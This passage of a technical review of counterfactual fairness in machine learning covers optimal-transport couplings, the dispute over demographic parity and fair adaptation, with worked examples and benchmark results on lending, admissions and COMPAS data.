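The independent coupling, which pairs each woman with a man drawn at random, meets the first condition, and the other two are easy to satisfy as well. Yet it would make almost any classifier look unfair. If a firm hires 30% of women and 30% of men, a random pair receives different decisions with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, however carefully the firm chooses. Only a classifier that makes the same prediction for everybody would treat all such pairs equally. Matching the distributions is not enough to make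 a counterpart meaningful, and De Lara and colleagues acknowledge that no quantitative rule selects the right coupling. They recommend optimal transport because it is practical to compute and they find its counterparts intuitively reasonable.

### The case for optimal transport

One argument for optimal transport is that it changes people as little as possible. De Lara and colleagues connect this to the philosopher David Lewis, who judged claims about what would have happened by looking at the most similar possible worlds in which the supposed change is true. But optimal transport minimises the average change over a whole group, which can be far from the smallest change for one person. In the earlier example, where women earn 30 and 50 and men earn 40 and 80, the man most similar to the woman on 50 is the one on 40. Optimal transport matches her with the man on 80 because it matches the woman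 on 30 with the man on 40. Her counterpart depends on who else is in the data, which has no parallel in Lewis's account.

Another argument for optimal transport is that it produces realistic counterparts, which is a reason to prefer it to a causal model that fits badly, but not to other couplings. De Lara and colleagues compared it with a linear causal model of the law school data. The causal model turns a black student into a white one by adding a constant to each score, and some of the resulting students had grade averages above the maximum of 4.0. An exact transport map cannot produce such students, but neither can any other coupling, including the independent one.

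The best argument is that optimal transport extends the idea of rank to several features. If the cost is the squared distance and the first group's distribution has a density, there is exactly one optimal map T (given finite variances), and it is the gradient of a convex function. For any two people x and y, this implies

(x − y) · (T(x) − T(y)) ≥ 0,

where the dot multiplies the differences feature by feature and adds the results. With one feature, the inequality means that the map never reverses anyone's order. With several features, the map can reverse the order on one of them if the others compensate.

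De Lara and colleagues illustrate this with the heights and weights of 247 men and 260 women. They ask what height and weight a man of 190 cm and 80 kg would have had as a woman. Their estimated map gives 177 cm and 59 kg, which is believable for a tall, slim woman.

Matching each feature separately by rank does not work as well. Suppose that tall men are usually heavy, while height and weight are almost unrelated among women. Separate rank matching would produce the right distributions of height and weight, but it would keep the men's strong link between the two and so create too many women who are both tall and heavy. De Lara and colleagues also found that, in the actual data, this method produced women unrepresentative of their group.

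Still, nobody can check whether Bob would have weighed 59 kg, and the answer depends on how much a centimetre counts relative to a kilogram in the cost. Suppose there are two men, Bob and one of 180 cm and 90 kg, and two women, one of 177 cm and 70 kg and one of 167 cm and 62 kg. Bob is taller and lighter than the other man, but the taller woman is also the heavier one, so no matching can preserve the order on both features. With the squared distance in centimetres and kilograms, the total cost is 1,222 if Bob is matched with the taller woman and 1,262 if he is matched with the shorter one, so his counterpart is the taller woman. If we measure height in metres instead, it hardly affects the cost. The totals become about 884 and 724, and Bob's counterpart is the shorter woman. Even multiplying all the heights in centimetres by 0.89 is enough to change the match.

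The best pairing also depends on the form of the cost. If we add up the absolute differences in centimetres and kilograms instead of their squares, both pairings have a total cost of 64. Whenever every man is taller and heavier than every woman, all pairings have the same total under this cost, so minimizing it does not single one out.

Kim and colleagues offer a reason for low-cost matching that doesn't rely on counterfactuals. A model can satisfy demographic parity overall and still treat women worse within a subgroup, such as people over 60. Suppose that a model's score changes by at most L for each unit of distance between people, and let T be the matching under which its scores for matched people differ least, by δ on average. Kim and colleagues prove that the gap between the two groups' average scores within a subgroup B is at most

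L √(average of ‖x − T(x)‖²) + D + Uδ.

D measures how much the men and women in B differ in their features, and U is a constant that depends on B and the two distributions. If matched people are close together, they tend to belong to the same subgroups, so equal treatment of pairs carries over to those subgroups. But the guarantee is weak where D is large, and it depends on which differences the distance measures.

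They propose a second cost that includes the outcome to be predicted, so that the matching favours people with the same outcome. The aim is to lose less accuracy when training a fair model. An auditor should be more cautious about using this cost, because if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, the standard for who counts as similar will too.

### Fairness relative to a coupling

Once someone has chosen a coupling, counterfactual fairness has a direct analogue. Let h(x, a) be the prediction for a person with features x in group a. De Lara and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair relative to a coupling π if

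h(x, 1) = h(x′, 0)

for every pair (x, x′) drawn from π, except possibly for a set of pairs with probability zero. For a classifier, this means that nobody flips.

Such a predictor always satisfies demographic parity. If a pair (X, X′) is drawn from π, then h(X, 1) and h(X′, 0) are equal with probability one, so they have the same distribution. X follows the women's distribution and X′ follows the men's, by the first condition on couplings. Predictions therefore have the same distribution for women and men, which is demographic parity.

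The proof doesn't require the coupling to be optimal or causally correct. Even a wrong coupling protects against unequal rates, provided that it reproduces the two observed distributions. (The result about equal flipsets in the flip test is a relative of this one, but it compares only the numbers of flips in each direction.)

Demographic parity does not imply counterfactual fairness, and the counterexample given by De Lara and colleagues also shows a limit of optimal transport. Suppose a feature X equals U in one group and −U in the other, where U is normally distributed with mean 0. X then has the same distribution in both groups. A classifier that approves everyone with X above 0 satisfies demographic parity, but in this causal model everyone would have received the opposite decision in the other group. Optimal transport pairs each person with someone who has the same X, so it finds no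 flips. The observed data would be the same if group membership had no effect on X, so no method that uses only these distributions can detect the problem.

### Choosing a matching so that a classifier passes

A classifier with demographic parity fails under some couplings but never under all of them. Suppose four women have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and four men have the same scores. A classifier approves the women with scores 1 and 2 and the men with scores 3 and 4. It approves half of each group, so demographic parity holds. The table compares two ways of pairing each woman with a man.

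| Woman's score | Decision | Man with the same score | Man two points away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | 1, rejected | 3, approved |
| 2 | approved | 2, rejected | 4, approved |
| 3 | rejected | 3, approved | 1, rejected |
| 4 | rejected | 4, approved | 2, rejected |

Matching each woman to the man with the same score flips all four women. Matching the women with scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the men with scores 3, 4, 1 and 2, respectively, flips none of them. Both matchings use every man exactly once, so both are valid deterministic models. But the classifier approves the lowest-scoring women and the highest-scoring men, which is hard to defend if the score measures anything relevant to the decision.

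De Lara and colleagues prove that such a coupling exists for every classifier with demographic parity. They pair each approved woman with an approved man drawn at random, and each rejected woman with a rejected man drawn at random. Because the approval rates are equal, the pairs reproduce both groups' distributions. In the example, the woman with a score of 1 is equally likely to be paired with the man with a score of 3 or the man with a score of 4.

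A version of the result holds when parity is only approximate. Kim and colleagues consider scores between 0 and 1 and assume that the features have densities. If the shares of women and men whose scores fall in any given set never differ by more than δ, then some transport map makes the average difference between matched scores at most 2δ. Conversely, if the average difference is at most δ under some transport map, the groups' average scores differ by at most δ.

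De Lara and colleagues warn that this makes fair-washing possible. A company could train a classifier with equal approval rates, construct a coupling under which nobody's decision flips, and present the result as evidence of counterfactual fairness. They conclude that practitioners must be able to justify their coupling unless legal experts have imposed one.

Requiring optimal transport would not stop a company from choosing the matching that most favours its model. Kim and colleagues define a model's fair matching function as the transport map that minimises the average difference between the model's scores for matched people. This is an optimal transport map whose cost function treats two people as similar when the model gives them similar scores. A company could use this map and truthfully report that it used optimal transport. A sensible safeguard is to fix the features, their scales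 and the cost function before running the classifier.

The same function is useful to an auditor because it shows which people a model treats as equivalents. If the groups are the same size and there are no tied scores, the auditor can compute it by sorting each group by score and pairing equal ranks. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how much the people in each pair differ in their features. Between two models of similar fairness and accuracy, they suggest preferring the one with the smaller distance. In the table, every matching without flips moves women by two points on average, although another matching would not move them at all. A large distance between pairs needs an explanation, even if the approval rates are equal.

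### Whether counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity

Being able to choose a convenient matching afterwards helps explain why Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva about whether counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent.

Both sides accept that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if the predictor uses only noise that is independent of the sensitive attribute. An appendix to the original paper by Kusner and colleagues already contained a similar result. It covers predictors whose noise terms can be computed exactly from the person's group and features, provided that any observed variables the predictor uses are independent of the group given the noise. De Lara and colleagues derive the implication from couplings. If the sensitive attribute is a root node and shares no hidden cause with the features, the causal model's coupling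 links the two observed distributions, so the short proof above applies.

Outside this case, the implication can fail. Suppose the sensitive attribute is religion, which depends partly on the region where a person was born. A lender's model uses only that region. Changing a person's religion would not change where they were born, so the model is counterfactually fair with respect to religion. But if the religions are unevenly spread across regions, their members receive loans at different rates. Silva stresses that the definition permits predictors to use causes of the sensitive attribute, and leaves it to people to decide whether those causes should also count as sensitive.

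The main dispute is over the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness. Silva objects that the causal model in the proof may not be the one that produced the person's features. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they are free to choose this model. They contrast their result with one by Hamed Nilforoshan and colleagues, who showed that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is already fixed. The two results are compatible, but what would have happened to a person depends on how their features actually arose, so a causal model built around the predictor's output justifies the predictor no better than a coupling built around its decisions.

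Silva also explains why parity can seem to be enough in simple examples. Suppose X = A + ε, where ε has the same distribution in both groups. Any predictor that is linear in A and X and satisfies demographic parity must then be a function of X − A, which equals ε. If a person's ε would have been the same in the other group, the predictor is counterfactually fair. But each person may have two different noise terms, ε₀ and ε₁, one for each group. The prediction could then change with the group, and neither the data nor an experiment could reveal this, just as the data could not reveal the correlation ρ in the salary example.

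A calculation based on an example in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows how much parity leaves open. Assume that the sensitive attribute shares no hidden cause with the decision. Some people would be hired in either group, some in neither, some only as women and some only as men. If the hiring rates are equal, the people who would be hired only as women must be as common as those who would be hired only as men. Let q be the share of each. The share of people who would receive the same decision in both groups is then 1 − 2q, and the data do not determine q. With a hiring rate of 50%, q can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so it is possible that everyone would receive the same decision in both groups, or that no one would. These are the two extremes in the table above.

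Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of statistical independences puts a lower limit on the share of people treated the same. They also show that, for discrete variables, the causal models in which a predictor is fair have zero volume within the set of models that satisfy the independences fairness requires. In the example, q can take a continuous range of values, and only q = 0 is fair. Fairness is still possible in practice, since a predictor that uses nothing influenced by the sensitive attribute has q = 0 by design. But evidence that q = 0 has to come from knowledge of the causes, not from equal rates.

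Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments raise a more practical disagreement. On the law school data, they compared the two fair models of Kusner and colleagues with a much simpler form of rank matching, which takes each prediction of an ordinary regression and moves it from its rank within its group to the same rank in the whole population's distribution of predictions. The simpler method had a typical error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the knowledge model, 0.908 for the remainders model and 0.881 for the regression. A statistical test found no sign that the knowledge model violated demographic parity, but it clearly rejected parity for the remainders model.

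That rejection helps test the remainders model's equations, but it does not show that the two criteria are equivalent. The model is fair according to its own equations, which treat the remainders as noise. If noise must be independent of the sensitive attribute, the failure of parity means the equations are wrong. Kusner and colleagues had noted that parity can test a model's assumptions in this way.

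Rosenblatt and Witter also argue that a fair method should keep people within each group in the order of their original predictions. Their simple method does this by design, while the two causal models ranked 40 Black men very differently from the regression and from each other. Silva replies that such differences are expected when models use different information to predict something as noisy as law grades. When Silva applied the same rank matching to students' actual grades and to the regression's predictions, the two orders agreed only weakly. Keeping the regression's order makes a method easier to explain, but this weak agreement gives little reason to think that the order is right.

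Researchers still disagree about whether a criterion that data can refute but never confirm is worth using. Silva thinks it is, because it forces people to state which information a predictor may use and why. Silva also recommends estimating ranges for counterfactual quantities that the data cannot determine exactly. For example, if a firm hires 30% of women and 30% of men, the reasoning of Fawkes and Evans implies that between 40% and 100% of people would have received the same decision in the other group. Narrowing this range requires assumptions about how each feature depends on the sensitive attribute and on the other features.

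## Fair adaptation: rewriting the data one variable at a time

Plečko and Meinshausen express such assumptions as a causal graph. Fair adaptation moves a person's features one at a time, causes before effects, whereas the flip test moves them all at once. Developers then train and run their predictor on the rewritten data, so the method changes decisions instead of only auditing them.

### Moving a record through the graph

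The developer chooses a causal graph and a baseline group, whose records stay unchanged. For everyone else, the procedure changes only the descendants of the sensitive attribute, meaning the variables that attribute influences directly or indirectly. For example, a woman's age stays the same if sex does not influence age.

In the lending graph, sex affects education and salary, and education affects salary. Let men be the baseline, and suppose education and salary are normally distributed as follows.

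| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | mean 12, standard deviation 2 | mean 14, standard deviation 2 |
| Salary given education x | mean 10 + 2x, standard deviation 4 | mean 14 + 2x, standard deviation 4 |

Suppose a woman has 13 years of education and a salary of 38. Fair adaptation rewrites her education first because education affects salary. Her 13 years are half a standard deviation above the women's mean, and the man at the same rank has 14 + 0.5 × 2 = 15 years.

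For salary, the procedure compares her with women who have the same education. Women with 13 years earn 10 + 2 × 13 = 36 on average, so her salary of 38 is half a standard deviation above their mean. Men with her new education of 15 years earn 14 + 2 × 15 = 44 on average, and a man at the same rank earns 44 + 0.5 × 4 = 46. Her record changes from (13, 38) to (15, 46).

The 8 added to her salary consists of 4 for the direct effect of sex and 4 for the two extra years of education. If the procedure had compared her with men who have 13 years of education, her new salary would have been 42, and the effect of sex through education would have stayed in the data.

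To state the procedure in general, write each variable as V = g(pa(V), U), where pa(V) stands for its direct causes. U is uniform between 0 and 1, and g increases with U. For a continuous variable, U is then the person's rank among people with the same causes. Let F(v | pa) be the share of people with causes pa whose value is at most v. The algorithm is:

1. Set A to the baseline value 0 for everyone.
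2. Go through the descendants of A in causal order. For each one, compute the person's rank from their actual values, U = F(V | pa(V)).
3. Replace V with V* = F⁻¹(U | pa(V)*), where pa(V)* contains the baseline value of A and the already transformed causes.

The procedure also rewrites the outcome in the training data this way. This step matters most when the developer leaves some mediators unchanged. New applicants have no recorded outcome, so the procedure rewrites only their features before the model makes a prediction.

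A developer could also train a model directly on the ranks, which contain no information about the group if the graph is right. Plečko and Meinshausen discuss this option but prefer transformed values, partly because people can read them. For example, a lender could show the woman the record (15, 46) that led to its decision.

### Quantile preservation

The algorithm produces the woman's true counterfactual only under quantile preservation, the assumption that a person's rank on each variable, given its causes, would be the same if they belonged to a different group. The published version of the paper calls the transformed person a "fair twin" and applies the assumption to every variable except the sensitive attribute and any mediators left unchanged.

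The assumption concerns a person's rank among people with the same causes, so their overall rank can change. Plečko and Meinshausen show the records of several non-white men aged 30 from the COMPAS data before and after adaptation to the white baseline. One man's prior offences fall from 17 to 13, while another's fall from 20 to 11. The adaptation first reduces the second man's juvenile felonies from two to zero, so it then gives him a number of prior offences suited to someone without juvenile felonies.

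They give several arguments for the assumption. Matching ranks moves each variable as little as possible and keeps people with the same causes in the same order. The noise may also represent upbringing, genes and other influences that would have been the same in the other group. Finally, they argue that it would be hard to call the result fair if very successful people lost their high ranks. This last argument gives a reason to treat people as if their ranks would persist, but it isn't evidence that they would. The argument from upbringing is about what would happen, but it is weaker for the part of a salary that depends on luck.

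### What the procedure guarantees

Plečko and Meinshausen prove two results for a predictor that uses only the adapted data. The first concerns groups. If the graph is right and the estimates are correct, predictions have the same distribution in both groups, whatever the predictor. The second concerns individuals. If quantile preservation also holds, each person receives the same prediction as they would have received in the other group. (Both statements take a simpler form here because the procedure adapts every mediator.)

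The group result follows from how ranks are distributed. A person's rank on a variable, given its causes, is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the causes are. If the variables share no hidden causes, the ranks on different variables are also independent of each other and of the sensitive attribute. The first transformed variable is a fixed function of its rank and of variables such as age, which have the same distribution in both groups. The second is a fixed function of its own rank, the first transformed variable and those same unaffected variables, and so on through the graph. The whole transformed record is therefore the same function of identically distributed inputs in both groups, so every prediction made from it has the same distribution in both. This argument does not use what a woman's rank would have been if she had been a man.

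The individual result depends on quantile preservation. Under this assumption, the woman in the example would have had the record (15, 46) as a man. The procedure leaves men's records unchanged, so the predictor would have received the same record that it receives for her after adaptation. If she would instead have had 14 years of education and a salary of 41, the predictor would have received that record, and its output could have been different.

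Adapting a record a second time changes nothing, so the predictor always gives a person and their fair twin the same prediction. In the terms of De Lara and colleagues, the predictor is fair relative to the coupling that the procedure creates. Quantile preservation turns this into counterfactual fairness.

Equal distributions after adaptation show that the estimation worked, but they are weak evidence that the arrows in the graph point the right way. Suppose the developer reversed the arrow between education and salary, adapting salary first and then education given salary. The ranks would still be uniform and independent, and the women's adapted records would still have the men's distribution, but individual women could receive different records.

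Other errors in the graph do leave a gap. Bothmann, Dandl and Schomaker (2023), in *Causal Fair Machine Learning via Rank-Preserving Interventional Distributions*, simulated credit data in which sex affected age, then ran fair adaptation with a graph that lacked the arrow from sex to age. The average difference between men's and women's predicted probability of being a good credit risk was 0.172 before adaptation and still 0.056 afterwards. Hidden common causes can have a similar effect. Plečko and Meinshausen consider the assumption that there are none the biggest limitation of their method, and say it is easy to construct examples in which hidden common causes make the procedure fail to remove discrimination.

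### Ties, lotteries and unordered categories

Ranks are unique only if no two people have the same value. Suppose X records whether someone has a degree (1) or not (0), and that 50% of the baseline group and 40% of the other group have one. Someone in the other group who has no degree could have any rank between 0 and 0.6. If their rank is below 0.5, they would have no degree in the baseline group either, but if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, they would have one. We can't tell from the data which case applies.

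The procedure therefore changes X from 0 to 1 with probability 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 for each member of the other group who has X = 0, and leaves those with X = 1 unchanged. The share with a degree becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5, as in the baseline group. For variables with more than two ordered values, such as the number of prior offences, the procedure solves an optimal transport problem between the two groups' probabilities, with a cost that grows faster than the size of the change. It then draws each person's new value from the resulting coupling.

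Giving everyone without a degree the average value of 1/6 would avoid the lottery, but it would not equalise decisions. A lender that approves people with a value above one half would still approve 40% of one group and 50% of the other. Averaging would make the groups' means equal, but not their distributions. Plečko and Meinshausen think averaging may be sensible for some numerical predictions, but they keep the lottery for yes/no decisions.

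One argument for such a lottery is that the people it chooses among are identical in the data and all have the same chance. The only alternatives that treat them identically are to move all of them or none. Plečko and Meinshausen add that if the baseline is the advantaged group, the lottery can serve as positive discrimination. They also describe a variant that adapts everyone to each baseline in turn and averages the two predicted probabilities, so that both groups share the burden of randomness.

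But two applicants with the same record may then receive different decisions, and the lender's only reason for rejecting one of them would be the draw. A rejected applicant might also be accepted by applying again, unless the lender stored the result of the first draw.

The lottery equalizes the distributions, but it also makes the individual counterparts less accurate. Under quantile preservation, one sixth of the people with X = 0 would have had a degree in the baseline group, but the lottery picks its sixth at random. It therefore gives a person with X = 0 the wrong value with probability 2 × 1/6 × 5/6, or about 28%. Leaving everyone at 0 would be wrong for only about 17%.

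The definition by Kusner and colleagues is easier to satisfy because it compares probabilities. Suppose the prediction equals the transformed X. A member of the other group with X = 0 then has a 1/6 chance of a favourable prediction, the same as their chance of having a degree had they belonged to the baseline group, so the lottery is fair to them in this sense. It is not fair in this sense to a member of the baseline group with X = 0, who is certain to receive an unfavourable prediction but would have entered the lottery as a member of the other group.

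More detailed data, where they exist, are a better solution. Plečko and Meinshausen point out that turning a continuous score into a yes/no variable destroys the ranks within each category. A lender that records exam marks instead of passes and fails has much less need for a lottery.

There are two ways to handle categories without a natural order, such as occupations. One is to order them by the rate of favourable outcomes in the baseline group and match ranks as before, which assumes that the same order holds in the other group. The other is to assign every change of category the same transport cost, which keeps as many people as possible in their original category.

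These options can change the categories of different people. Suppose 40% of women work in clerical jobs, 30% in sales and 30% in management, while the figures for men are 20%, 30% and 50%. If loan repayment rates rank the jobs in that order, rank matching moves half of the clerical workers to sales and two thirds of the sales workers to management, so 40% of women change jobs. With equal costs, half of the clerical workers move directly to management and nobody else moves, so only 20% of women change jobs. Both results match the men's distribution exactly. With more categories, the second option can have several optimal solutions, in which case the cost does not determine who moves where.

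### Estimating the ranks

Developers must estimate the conditional distributions from data. Plečko and Meinshausen use quantile regression forests, a variant of the random forest. A random forest uses many decision trees, each sorting people into small groups with similar values of a variable's causes. An ordinary forest predicts the variable's average value in these groups. A quantile regression forest keeps the whole distribution of values, so it can provide a person's rank and the value at a given rank. Plečko and Meinshausen caution that forests may perform worse when the spread of a variable depends on its causes.

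Plečko and Bennett (2024) released version 1.0.0 of the software, an R package called *fairadapt*, in September 2024. Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen (2024) describe it in a paper also titled *fairadapt*. The package offers linear quantile regression and neural networks as well as forests. On simulated university admissions data with 500 applicants for training and 500 for testing, the forest took 0.9 seconds, the linear method 0.4 and the neural network 96.8.

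Users can check the fit by cross-validation, which means estimating the model on one part of the data and testing it on another. If a model predicts q as the value at rank τ and the actual value is v, the error is

τ(v − q) if v is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − v) otherwise.

For each variable, the package averages this error over τ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. A small error means the model estimates the distributions well, but the graph may still have the wrong arrows.

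In the admissions example, adaptation reduced the gap between men's and women's average final scores from 0.70 to 0.07. The graph in the code had no arrow from gender to the final score, so the procedure could not remove a direct effect. When Plečko and colleagues specified only the order of the variables, which allows each variable to depend on all earlier ones, the gap fell to 0.006. They describe the two specifications as equivalent, mistakenly saying that the graph omits no arrows. Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the difference between them.

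The package can also list people beside their fair twins. In an example with US census data, women are the baseline, and the package estimates what male employees would earn if they were women. A 64-year-old man's salary falls from about $43,000 to $36,200, and a 38-year-old man's falls from about $99,000 to $82,000, while their ages stay the same. Plečko and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to justify decisions and to reconsider the assumed graph, since an implausible twin may point to a mistake in it.

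The 2024 version also relaxes some original assumptions. The sensitive attribute may now have causes of its own, and some noise terms may be correlated if the user marks them in the graph. The function returns an error when it cannot compute the adaptation from the graph. It still handles only two groups at a time, and it does not correct for selection bias.

For COMPAS, Plečko and colleagues measured how much predictions vary across repeated runs of the procedure. They trained on 6,000 people, tested on 1,214, and made 50 runs for each of two sources of uncertainty, the limited sample and the lottery for discrete variables. More data would reduce only the first. They warn against averaging a person's predictions over the runs, because the averages no longer satisfy the group guarantee. However, their code uses the same 50 classifiers in both analyses, each trained on a different resample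 of the data. The spread they attribute to the lottery therefore includes differences between the classifiers, so the lottery probably contributes less than they report.

### Early results on Adult and COMPAS

Plečko and Meinshausen tested fair adaptation on the Adult data, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on COMPAS, with race recorded as white or non-white. They randomly split each dataset 20 times, using 75% for training and 25% for testing. For each split, they measured accuracy and the parity gap, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

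They compared the method with two ordinary random forests, one of which did not use the sensitive attribute, and with two methods designed for demographic parity, reweighing and the reductions approach. Reweighing weights each training example according to its combination of group and outcome. The reductions approach trains a classifier under an explicit parity constraint, and they tried three tolerances for that constraint.

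On Adult, no other method beat fair adaptation on both accuracy and parity. On COMPAS, only reweighing did, and only marginally. Fair adaptation could therefore compete with established ways of reducing the parity gap. However, reweighing and reductions used logistic regression, while the two simple baselines used random forests. Part of any difference in accuracy may therefore come from the type of classifier, so the results don't isolate the effect of the adaptation.

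The Adult result also applies only to a selected part of the data. The assumed graph requires sex to be unrelated to age and race, but women in the data are more often Black and in their early twenties than men are. Plečko and Meinshausen attribute this to biased sampling. They kept only white people and removed men at random until both sexes had the same age distribution, which left 26,052 of the 48,842 records. A developer who must make decisions about everybody cannot solve the problem this way. For COMPAS, they concede that readers may doubt the assumption of no hidden common causes.

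### Rank-preserving interventional distributions

Bothmann and colleagues use almost the same calculation for a different purpose. Their target comes from *What Is Fairness?* (2022), which proposes basing decisions on a "fictitious, normatively desired" world. In that world, the sensitive attribute has no effect on the outcome, directly or through other variables. A woman's sex stays the same, but it has not affected her education, salary or chance of repaying a loan.

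To construct this world, they intervene on the mediators and the outcome but not on sex itself. Take a mediator with value x for a woman whose other causes are c. Her rank is

p = P(X ≤ x | C = c, A = 1),

and her new value x̃ is the one that satisfies

P(X ≤ x̃ | C = c̃, A = 0) = p,

where c̃ contains the new values of any causes that sex affects. Bothmann and colleagues call the result a rank-preserving interventional distribution. For the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 38, it gives (15, 46) again.

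Plečko and Meinshausen interpret these numbers as the record she would have had as a man, which is a claim about the world and may be false. Bothmann and colleagues instead define them as her record in a world that keeps everyone's rank. People may object to this definition, but it can't be false. Bothmann and colleagues acknowledge that other interventions would also remove the effects of sex, and that choosing women as the reference group would give an equally valid fair world.

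They therefore don't have to claim that quantiles are in fact preserved, or rely on the philosophically disputed idea of intervening on someone's sex or race. But they also can't say what would have happened to this particular woman. They call the approach "quasi-individual" because nobody can identify causal effects on single individuals.

The estimation is simpler too. It fits one model for each group to predict a variable's average from its causes, then ranks people by their residuals, the differences between actual and predicted values. The woman's salary is 2 above the prediction for women with 13 years of education, which puts her at about the 69th percentile of women's residuals. The men's residual at that percentile is also 2, and adding it to the prediction of 44 for men with 15 years gives 46. This works well if residuals have the same spread at every level of the causes. If salaries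 vary much more among highly educated women, a residual of 2 is high for a less educated woman and middling for a highly educated one, but the method gives both the same rank.

For yes/no variables, the residual method uses predicted probabilities and requires no lottery, but it relies on other variables, such as age, to break ties. If the degree example has no other variables, every woman without a degree has a residual of −0.4 and is placed at the 60th percentile. The men's residual at that percentile is 0.5, so her new value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The formula would give every woman a degree, although only half of the men have one.

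Bothmann and colleagues compared the two methods in 1,000 simulated credit datasets, each with 10,000 people for training and 1,000 for testing. They also simulated the fair world, so they could check the results against it. A statistical test detected a difference between the adapted and true distributions of savings in 27.6% of runs for *fairadapt* and 0.4% for their method. For credit risk, the figures were 17.9% and 0%. The correlation between people's estimated and true ranks in predicted risk was 0.81 for *fairadapt* and 0.89 for their method.

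This comparison favours the residual method, whose models had the same form as the equations that generated the data, while *fairadapt* used forests with default settings. Even so, *fairadapt* brought the average difference between men's and women's risk predictions slightly closer to zero, from 0.112 to 0.0008, compared with −0.0016 for the residual method. The difference varied more between runs with *fairadapt*.

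They also applied both methods to the German Credit data on 1,000 loan applicants. Both raised women's predicted creditworthiness on average, and both changed savings more than any other feature. But no woman was among the four with the largest increases under both methods. With the residual method, those four were all between 20 and 22 years old, while with *fairadapt* they were between 24 and 37. The choice of method is therefore likely to affect who is identified as most affected by discrimination.

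### A newer benchmark on mortgage data

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) compared the methods on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. The researchers trained one model on the original data and one on each adapted version, and tested each model on the same kind of data. The table gives the differences between the two groups in percentage points. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen approved applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one.

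| | Original data | *fairadapt* | Residual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted approval rate | 19.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| False positive rate | 16.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| False negative rate | 17.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Share of predicted approvals that are correct | 10.9 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| AUC | 0.716 | 0.712 | 0.713 |

All of the gaps nearly disappear, while AUC hardly changes. By a well-known theorem, the last three gaps can't all be zero unless the groups have equal rates of actual positive outcomes or the predictions are perfect. Leininger and colleagues explain that adaptation makes these rates equal, since it rewrites the outcomes as well as the features. They argue that accuracy on the original outcomes is a poor standard if those outcomes reflect discrimination.

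That argument is reasonable here because the outcome is a lender's past decision, not whether the borrower repaid. But it also means that the AUC figures measure success at predicting different outcomes, so they don't show that a lender could use the adapted model and predict actual outcomes equally well.

To check whether adaptation had produced a fair world, Leininger and colleagues trained models on the original data under increasingly strict parity constraints. Stricter constraints lowered AUC on the original test data but raised it on the adapted test data. In 25 simulated datasets, they also raised AUC on data from the true fair world. The researchers conclude that both methods successfully approximate the fair world.

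However, replacing each Black applicant's record with a randomly drawn white applicant's would tend to pass the same check, because the independent coupling also gives both groups the same distribution. The benchmark is good evidence that both methods equalise groups in real data of this size, but passing it doesn't show that the counterparts are well chosen rather than arbitrary.

Leininger and colleagues also treated every effect of race on loan approval as unjust, including effects through the loan amount and the applicant's debts. A lender might consider some of these differences legitimate grounds for a decision and want to leave those features unchanged.

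## Mediators whose group differences are accepted as fair

A lender may accept that men and women differ in education and still object to unequal pay for equal education. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, introduced the term "resolving variable" for a variable, such as education here, that the sensitive attribute influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Any other variable shows unresolved discrimination if the attribute influences it along at least one path that does not pass through a resolving variable.

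Fair adaptation lets the developer name the resolving variables, R. The procedure keeps their recorded values and uses them to adapt the variables they influence. If education is resolving, the woman with 13 years of education and a salary of 38 keeps her 13 years and is compared with men who have the same education. Her record becomes (13, 42) instead of (15, 46), which leaves out the half of the salary increase that came through education.

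The group guarantee becomes weaker too. Predictions may differ between men and women, but they must have the same distribution if an intervention gives everyone the same value r of the resolving variables:

Ŷ(A = 0, R = r) has the same distribution as Ŷ(A = 1, R = r), for every r.

A predictor usually needs to know a person's group to meet this condition. Suppose a lender scores people by a weighted sum of education and salary. To remove the direct effect of sex on salary, it must add 4 to women's salaries, which it can't do without knowing who is a woman. Kilbertus and colleagues show that in such a linear model, a predictor without access to the attribute has to ignore salary altogether, so it also loses the salary differences that come from education, which the lender had accepted.

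A resolving variable keeps every influence on it, including unfair ones. In the simulated admissions data, gender affects earlier education, and both affect an entrance test. When Plečko and colleagues treated the test as resolving, the gap in final scores after adaptation was 0.30, compared with 0.07 when there were no resolving variables. The test score still reflected gender's effect on education, even though they had adapted education.

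### A judgement that data cannot settle

The standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley. In the data on 4,526 applicants used in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018), the university admitted 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and within departments their chances were slightly better than men's. Plečko and Meinshausen suggest treating department choice as resolving if one believes that everyone chooses freely. Someone who believes that schools had steered girls away from certain subjects would disagree, and the admissions data would look the same whichever belief is true.

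Whether a variable is accepted as fair can also depend on the purpose of the decision. Plečko and Meinshausen would not want men's strength to give them an advantage in recruitment for an athletics training programme, but might accept strength as a criterion for a physical job. In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) make the same point about fitness tests, which may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. The effect of sex on strength is the same in all these cases, so measuring it more precisely would not help decide where its influence is fair.

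In some cases the law determines which mediators' group differences are accepted as fair, for instance when an American employer can show a business necessity. Plečko and colleagues leave the choice of mediators to social scientists who know the context.

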